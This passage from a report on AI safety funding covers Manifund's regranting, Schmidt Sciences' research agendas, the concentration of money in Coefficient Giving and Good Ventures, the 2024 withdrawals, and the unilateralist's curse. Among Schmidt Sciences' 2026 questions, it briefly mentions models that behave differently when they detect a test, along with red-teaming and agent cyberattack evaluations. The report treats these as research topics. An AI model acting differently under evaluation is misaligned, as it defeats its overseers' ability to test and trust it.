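Recipients make a more modest but more convincing case for regranting. Jesse Hoogland, who founded Timaeus, said that Manifund's money let the group start months earlier. In October 2023 Joel Becker, another regrantor, spent $7,200 on five weeks of work by Rob Long, a researcher on AI consciousness who would otherwise have been applying for jobs. A year later Long founded Eleos AI, which went on to evaluate the welfare of Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4. Manifund chose these examples too, and recipients have good reason to be grateful. Still,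 few large funders would have handled a request for $7,200. Longview, for instance, rarely considers grants under $200,000.

Manifund hoped to raise $2 million to $5 million for 2026. It also planned to ask regrantors who work at AI companies to fund part of their own budgets, now that many of them were becoming rich enough to do so.

### Schmidt Sciences' research agenda

Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and his wife, Wendy, founded Schmidt Sciences. Its staff write a research agenda, ask for proposals that fit it and choose among them with help from outside reviewers. They drafted their first AI safety agenda in September 2024. Schmidt Sciences' *New $10 Million AI Safety Science Program Launched for Foundational Research* (2025) announced the first awards on 11 February 2025. The $10 million programme supported 27 projects, or about $370,000 each, and offered the researchers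 computing power and access to OpenAI's models.

Schmidt Sciences' draft agenda, *SAFE-AI* (2024), was mainly about how to test language models. Tests quickly go out of date as models improve, and a model may already have seen the questions during training. The draft excluded catastrophic risks (including models' cybersecurity capabilities), policy research, red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses) and new methods for making models safer.

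The staff seem to have applied these limits loosely. *CS professors Daniel Kang and Bo Li join Schmidt Sciences AI Safety* (Adams, 2025) describes two of the 27 projects, both at the University of Illinois. Kang planned to measure how well AI agents can carry out complex cyberattacks. Li planned a virtual environment that would use red-teaming algorithms to evaluate agents automatically, and wanted to find out how much access to a model different kinds of evaluation require.

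Schmidt Sciences issued a second request for proposals, *Safety in the Inference-Time Compute Paradigm* (2025), on 13 March 2025. It asked applicants to name the most critical safety problem or opportunity arising from inference-time compute, the computation a model uses while answering. Newer models were using much more of it to reason through problems step by step. Applicants had seven weeks to respond in up to 500 words, and the staff invited some to submit full proposals for up to $500,000. Schmidt Sciences' *Advancing the Fundamental Science of Trustworthy AI* lists 20 projects on the subject. According to Tech Policy Lab's *Co-Director receives Schmidt Sciences award* (2026), Aylin Caliskan of the University of Washington received $300,000 to study when and why language models show motivated reasoning, the human habit of arguing toward a conclusion one already favours.

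The 2026 request was much broader and offered larger grants. Schmidt Sciences set three aims:

- explain and predict why models learn goals that fail in new situations or under pressure;
- develop more reliable tests, and methods that change what a model learns as well as what it says;
- find ways to oversee AI systems that outperform humans, and reduce the risks from AI agents interacting with each other.

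Applicants could ask Schmidt Sciences for up to $1 million, or for $1 million to $5 million or more, over one to three years. Its staff preferred ambitious proposals in the larger tier. The full agenda, which Schmidt Sciences also posted on the forum LessWrong, has eight groups of questions on testing alone, including how to get useful results from a model that behaves differently when it detects a test. Proposals didn't have to match a question word for word, but they had to serve the same scientific purpose.

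Applications closed on 17 May, and Schmidt Sciences promised decisions that summer. Its programme page listed no 2026 awards in September, and the short news list on its home page showed none in mid-November. Schmidt Sciences may have told the winners privately, since Caliskan's university announced her award from the 2025 round only in April 2026.

The Long-Term Future Fund let applicants choose a question and then persuade the managers that it mattered. Schmidt Sciences largely chooses the questions before anyone applies. This can draw in academics who would not have thought of working on AI safety, and several teams working on related questions can compare results. But researchers whose work falls outside the funder's interests have to wait for those interests to change. The 2024 draft agenda excluded new methods for making models safer, but by 2026 Schmidt Sciences was asking for them.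 The 2025 request excluded broad alignment theory unless it concerned inference-time compute, which left little room for agent foundations. EA Funds defends open applications by saying it expects them to turn up projects that nobody would have thought to request.

The rules also favour established institutions. According to Schmidt Sciences' *Science of Trustworthy AI Program Frequently Asked Questions* (2026), the money must go to a charity or its equivalent, and companies can take part only as partners. Overhead can't exceed 10% of the budget. Schmidt Sciences funds large multi-year projects through one-year gifts, and each new gift depends on progress. This lets staff stop funding work that is going badly, but makes it harder for a university to offer a young researcher a three-year contract. It will pay several years in advance where the law or a university's rules require it.

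Some of the research Schmidt Sciences manages also has other backers. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *$10m Fund for Multi-Agent Safety* announced a separate request for proposals in 2026, issued jointly with Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind and the British research agency ARIA, with support from Google's philanthropic arm. The request offered up to $1 million per project for research on large numbers of AI agents that belong to different owners, with decisions due in autumn 2026.

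## Does reliance on one funder narrow the research that gets done?

A dominant funder could narrow a field without meaning to. Recipients who cannot replace its money try to guess what it wants before proposing anything. Work that its staff overlook, or don't feel able to judge, is hard to fund at all. Newcomers choose the topics that attract grants, and after a few years hardly anyone is left to revive the others. Any of these effects might not occur even if the others do, and the evidence is better for some than for others.

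Jack Lewars, who advises wealthy donors, defended a version of this argument in July 2026. He said he would rather see two funders the size of Coefficient Giving in 2027 than one Coefficient Giving twice its present size. He compared the current funding landscape to a monopsony, a market with many sellers and one buyer. He considers funding too concentrated if no other funder could become a recipient's majority funder when the main one withdrew, and he thinks this is often the case. Lewars runs an advisory firm and a small global health fund, both of which could gain if donors spread their money more widely. He discloses this conflict and tells readers to discount his view accordingly.

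The monopsony comparison describes prices less well than it describes what sellers choose to make. Sellers with one big customer tend to make what that customer likes. A sole buyer also usually pushes prices down, as the only employer in a town can pay low wages, but Coefficient Giving has been pushing them up. Its staff encourage strong grantees to consider larger budgets and higher salaries, according to its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026).

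The result of Lewars's test depends on the recipient. Several funders could take over a $50,000 project. But in 2026 Coefficient Giving's grantmakers recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, or about $35 million a year. Going by the 2026 forecasts, only Longview, the OpenAI Foundation and Macroscopic could cover half of that annual amount without giving up most of their other grants. The OpenAI Foundation also controls OpenAI, whose agents Redwood had just investigated.

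Lewars, an adviser, recalls strategy meetings in which organisations tried to guess what the funder wanted, asking what Coefficient Giving would think of an idea. This is one person's recollection, and the events of 2024 are better documented.

### What Good Ventures stopped funding in 2024

In 2024 Good Ventures announced that it would leave "a handful of sub-causes", which made up less than 5% of its annual grantmaking and less than 10% of any one focus area. It said that working on so many causes had stretched it too thin, and that its leaders wanted to concentrate on strategies they felt more committed to. It also said that the decision was its own and not made by Open Philanthropy's staff. It expected to leave some good opportunities unfunded and hoped other donors would support them.

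Neither organisation listed the sub-causes in its announcement, so recipients and observers pieced together a list. It included the welfare of wild animals and invertebrates, and research on digital minds (whether AI systems could matter morally). It also included much of the rationalist community, the network around the forum LessWrong, which includes MIRI and Oliver Habryka's Lightcone Infrastructure. Many Republican-leaning think tanks had also lost Good Ventures' support.

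In *An update from Good Ventures*, Alexander Berger called such heavy reliance on one funder "a structural risk". Habryka, replying to him and Dustin Moskovitz, disputed that Good Ventures was simply concentrating on fewer priorities. Lightcone worked on AI safety, which was still a priority, yet Open Philanthropy could no longer fund it. To Habryka, this looked like "blacklisting various specific methods, associations or conclusions". He also said that Open Philanthropy had discouraged him for years from working on the Survival and Flourishing Fund and on Lightspeed Grants, a platform meant to bring in more donors, and that it had turned down Lightspeed without asking what it would cost.

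Moskovitz answered that he couldn't know every grantee, that he had tried narrower fixes first, and that "broad strokes were pragmatically needed". He objected when people reduced his reasons to public relations. He said that "energy, attention, stress, political influence" were scarcer for him than money, and that he didn't want to find out he had paid for a platform for someone he loathed. He accepted, based on Habryka's account of how people felt, that his decisions had had an unintended chilling effect. He was also sorry if Open Philanthropy had discouraged efforts to find other funders.

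Habryka went further in *Oliver Habryka on OpenPhil and GoodVentures*, a May 2025 podcast. He claimed that a project had to be obviously safe for Moskovitz's reputation, because Open Philanthropy's staff had too little contact with Good Ventures to argue for exceptions. The hosts warned that the episode was one-sided, and Open Philanthropy sent a written response. One commenter thought Moskovitz's objections to the rationalists were mainly moral. If Habryka is right about the limited contact, though, Moskovitz's motive matters little to an applicant. Staff would have to guess what he would accept, grantees would have to guess what staff would accept, and both groups would tend to be cautious.

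Open Philanthropy had also begun withdrawing from some of Lightcone's work before the 2024 decision. According to Open Philanthropy's *Lightcone Infrastructure General Support 2023*, the nonprofit received $2.96 million over two years, including a $370,000 "exit grant" for its work outside LessWrong.

Other funders replaced part of the money. A staff member of the research group Rethink Priorities reported in *Has your organisation lost funding due to the Good Ventures* that the Navigation Fund, another foundation, would sustain the group's insect welfare work through 2026. Other projects had no secure funding. The group had probably also lost significant money for work on digital sentience, and had replaced some of it but had no long-term commitments. Lightcone Infrastructure reported in *Our 2026 Fundraiser* that it had raised $1.46 million of the $2 million it wanted. Lightcone runs a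 popular forum whose readers donate, so it was better placed than most groups to survive such a loss.

One Recommender in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2024 round estimated that the groups Good Ventures wouldn't fund had access to only about a quarter of the field's philanthropic money. He thought they had to meet a standard 1.5 to 3 times as high as other applicants did, even though the fund had spent well over its planned budget in response to the funding gaps. His estimates are rough, but they indicate a real narrowing in what could get funded.

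Some of the narrowing was temporary. In October 2025 Berger announced that Good Ventures would again consider funding work on digital minds and, case by case, a wider range of right-of-centre AI policy work. By then Rob Long's Eleos AI was already working on digital minds.

### Unfunded, rejected or funded later

Comparing grant lists is an unreliable way to find out what the largest funder misses, because a name missing from Coefficient Giving's public database proves little. Berger (2025) explained in *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025* that the database generally omits money that other donors give on the organisation's advice. Such donors supplied about 15% of what Coefficient Giving raised or directed in 2024.

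This uncertainty matters most for advocacy. The Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended $1.6 million for the AI Policy Institute in 2025 and $516,000 for Encode, which also campaigns on AI policy. If either group were missing from Coefficient Giving's grants database, that could mean Coefficient Giving had turned it down, never considered it, or pointed another donor toward it.

Other recipients have a clearer history. The amounts below come from the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2025 round.

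| Recipient | 2025 award | History with Coefficient Giving or Good Ventures | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI | $1.61 million | Good Ventures had stopped funding it by late 2024 | Dropped |
| Lightcone Infrastructure | $1.31 million | $2.96 million in 2023, then the withdrawal | Dropped |
| Foundation for American Innovation, a right-of-centre think tank | $0.78 million | Good Ventures had stopped by late 2024, but reopened the area case by case in 2025 | Dropped, could return |
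| Center for AI Safety and its Action Fund | $1.06 million | No Open Philanthropy money in late 2024 | Unfunded, reason unknown |
| Timaeus | $0.28 million | $3.5 million in 2025 | Funded later |
| Five agent foundations groups and researchers | $1.44 million | A "high bar" for the topic in 2025 | Discouraged as a topic |

The five in the last row are AFFINE, CORAL, the Eisenstat Research Program, James Payor and John Wentworth. None of these entries documents a rejected application. The clearest refusal on record is in Habryka's account of Lightspeed.

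An organisation can also miss out on funding for practical reasons. Private foundations can't give to US political campaigns, and many think tanks outside the United States don't want to appear influenced by an American funder. Sometimes no grantmaker has had time to consider the organisation. Peter Favaloro, who worked on technical AI safety grants at Open Philanthropy, wrote that a shortage of grantmakers had limited his team's giving. He added that when the team looked for projects it had missed, it found surprisingly few excellent ones that were ready to start.

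The Survival and Flourishing Fund's grants also suggest that one funder is not to blame for everything. Its turn-taking method lets a single convinced evaluator fund a project, which should suit an unfashionable agenda. Yet the five agent foundations recipients got only about 4% of the 2025 round. Including five recipients doing related work (PIBBSS, the Topos Institute, David Lorell, Live Theory and the Mathematical Metaphysics Institute) raises the figure to about 9%. Part of the reason may be that researchers can now run many experiments on capable language models, which would have drawn people away from theory whoever the funder was.

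### Twenty-one research areas

Agent foundations is still the best example of a possible blind spot, because Open Philanthropy explained why it was reluctant to fund the field. But its wider programme of technical research does not seem narrow. In early 2025 it invited proposals and expected to spend about $40 million over five months. Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* covered 21 areas, from finding inputs that make models misbehave to estimating the probability of very rare failures. Applicants needed only 300 words to start, and could ask for anything from computing credits to support for launching a new organisation.

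However, the areas did not have equal chances. The list marked eight favourites with stars and used daggers for three areas that faced a high bar: more transparent model architectures, conceptual work on AI risk (which included research on the nature of agency), and new "moonshots" for aligning superintelligence. Staff advised applicants who were considering several areas to avoid those with daggers, and said the list leaned toward areas their evaluators knew.

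A longer guide to the call gives two reasons for the high bar on agency research. The funder thought the topic had attracted more intellectual interest than its progress justified, and wrote that "we may lack the expertise to distinguish useful proposals from off-target proposals". The first reason is a judgement about the research and may well be right. With the second, the funder admits that good proposals could fail because nobody there can recognise them. Another large funder with the right expertise would help with that problem much more than a larger budget at the same funder would.

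The advice about daggers is also the most direct evidence that newcomers adjust their topics, since following it meant doing so, but how many did is unknown. One researcher who welcomed the call was sad that it included so little on alignment itself, meaning how to build a system that does what its developer intended. He conceded that much of the work he wanted needs near-frontier models and suits AI companies better than nonprofits.

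Since then Coefficient Giving has relied less on open applications. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* (2026) reports that staff closed a call for proposals to free time for founding new organisations, because important gaps had drawn no good applications. Founding organisations can broaden the field if staff identify the right gaps.

### The case for one large funder

Coefficient Giving has publicly called for more AI safety funders, which suggests that it isn't trying to control the field. Its *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) acknowledges that funding was concentrated in Coefficient Giving and Good Ventures, and that other funders could correct their blind spots. The one blind spot it names is that Coefficient Giving was slow to see that better AI models were making technical safety research more worthwhile. Coefficient Giving was glad that the AI Safety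 Tactical Opportunities Fund had paid for some of this research in the meantime. It then caught up quickly, raising its commitments to technical safety, security and fieldbuilding from $168 million in 2024 to $351 million in 2025, and committing another $352 million in August 2026 alone.

According to the same appeal, Coefficient Giving could typically offer outside donors opportunities 2 to 5 times as cost-effective as Good Ventures' marginal AI safety grants. This was a pitch to donors, and the figure partly reflects how valuable a second funder is to groups that want one. Even so, if the figure is accurate, the largest donor's limits were leaving some of the best work short of money.

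Scale also has advantages. Lewars concedes that established grantmakers have the most expertise, that new ones would make worse grants at first, and that they would probably poach staff from the old ones. Several funders can duplicate each other's checks, accidentally fund the same thing twice, or each wait for someone else to go first, a problem Lightcone Commons tries to solve with its cost-sharing rule. A large organisation can also move quickly. In 2026 Coefficient Giving took 12 days from the first conversation to approve $10 million for the Fields medallist Jacob Tsimerman to start an institute that draws top mathematicians into AI safety. A typical grant there now needs active approval from only one person besides its main investigator. This leaves more room for individual judgement, but it also lets two people decide whether a group survives.

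The strongest point in favour of the dominant funder is the amount of money it gives. Everyone else together gave about $154 million in 2025. A field with only that much money, split among a dozen equal funders, would probably have supported fewer kinds of research than the actual field did with $554 million. Lewars's choice between one Coefficient Giving and two holds total funding fixed, so it is useful for deciding where new donors should give, but it doesn't show that the field would have been broader without Good Ventures.

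### The unilateralist's curse

Having more funders also creates more chances for one of them to overestimate a harmful project and fund it. The philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg call this kind of problem the unilateralist's curse. If several well-meaning people can each take an action alone, the one who most overestimates its value decides whether it happens.

Suppose each funder has a 10% chance of mistaking a particular harmful project for a good one. If *n* funders judge independently, the chance that at least one funds it is 1 − 0.9ⁿ. Having more funders also raises the chance that someone recognises a good project whose merit is hard to see. If each funder has a 30% chance of recognising it, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.7ⁿ.

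| Independent funders | Chance that someone backs the harmful project | Chance that someone backs the good, unusual project |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 30% |
| 5 | 41% | 83% |
| 15 | 79% | over 99% |

Whether more funders are better depends on how common harmful projects are and how much damage they do. Most failed research only wastes money, so the right-hand column should count for more for most agendas. The left-hand column matters for work that could speed up dangerous capabilities and for clumsy political campaigns that discredit other groups' campaigns.

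Lewars takes the objection seriously, but replies that he wants only a handful of professional funders, probably fewer than fifteen, and that a lone funder can also make harmful grants, with no peer to dissuade it. In the example, though, even five funders quadruple the risk if each decides alone. His better reply is that funders can discuss grants with each other. Bostrom and his co-authors recommend something similar, a principle of conformity under which people in this position give weight to what the group would decide.

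But conformity also makes unusual projects less likely to be funded. If five funders back a project only when at least three of them like it, the chance of funding the harmful project falls below 1%, but the chance of funding the unusual one falls to 16%, about half what it would be with a single funder. Funders who want variety therefore need to defer to each other only on projects that could do serious harm, and accept each other's odd choices on the rest.

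### New funders, same evaluators

The table assumes that funders judge independently, and they often don't. *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker* (Hazell, 2026) estimates that only 30 to 60 people worldwide do this work. Some evaluators, including Zvi Mowshowitz, Nate Soares and Asya Bergal, have served more than one funder. Coefficient Giving also advises dozens of other AI safety donors. If every evaluator had the same opinions, fifteen funders would be no more likely than one to spot an unusual project.

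The 2024 withdrawals suggest that having separate donors can still widen the range of work that gets funded. Tallinn's evaluators came from much the same circles as Open Philanthropy's staff, and some worked for groups that Good Ventures had dropped. He kept funding MIRI, Lightcone and the Foundation for American Innovation because he did not share Moskovitz's limits. Moskovitz had once proposed giving money to an independent regranter to fund work he didn't want to answer for, but his team persuaded him that critics would hold him responsible anyway. A donor who feels answerable for every grant can't easily create variety by delegating, and having a second donor avoids that problem.

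A second donor is less help with agent foundations, partly because few people are able to judge the work. It also leaves these researchers heavily dependent on Tallinn, who could become their dominant funder. Schmidt Sciences uses outside academic reviewers, who probably overlap least with the usual pool of reviewers, but it has a small budget and sets its own questions. The funders' shared exposure to AI company valuations affects when several of them might have to cut back together more than it affects which topics they prefer.

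### Can large organisations diversify?

In late 2024 one effective altruist argued that, as a matter of arithmetic, most large organisations cannot diversify their funding. Recipients' average reliance on a funder, weighted by budget, must equal that funder's share of all the money in the field. He put Open Philanthropy's share of effective altruist funding in 2023 at 89%. Small groups can rely on it much less than that because their budgets hardly affect the average, but large ones must then rely on it more.

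For example, suppose that in 2025 small AI safety groups spent $100 million of the field's $554 million and got only 30% of their money from Coefficient Giving. They would have received $30 million of its $400 million. The other $370 million would have gone to the remaining groups, covering about 81% of their $454 million in spending.

Many of Coefficient Giving's top grantees want no more than a minority of their funding from any one source. Even with a limit of one half, other funders would have to match every dollar Coefficient Giving gives. In 2025 other funders gave $154 million against its $400 million, which left about 62% of its money unmatched. On the 2026 forecasts in the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, they would give $780 million against its $1 billion, leaving only 22% unmatched. There would then be enough money from other funders, in total, for most large groups to get half their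 funding elsewhere.

Grantees would still need the new funders to like the same projects, and most of the new money would come from three of those funders. Resolution, which has a $160 million grant, could perhaps replace half of it by persuading Longview or the OpenAI Foundation to contribute, but it would then need to keep both funders.

It is also uncertain where new donors will give. Lewars doubts that any large grantmaker can more than double its giving in a year, and expects a large influx of money to go unspent if it all goes to the largest ones. Coefficient Giving's AI safety commitments are on track to nearly triple in 2026, so it may be able to spend more than he expects. If Anthropic's employees give through Coefficient Giving, recipients will gain donors whose restrictions differ from Moskovitz's, which would help the kinds of groups he stopped funding, but the same staff would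 still judge the agent foundations proposals.
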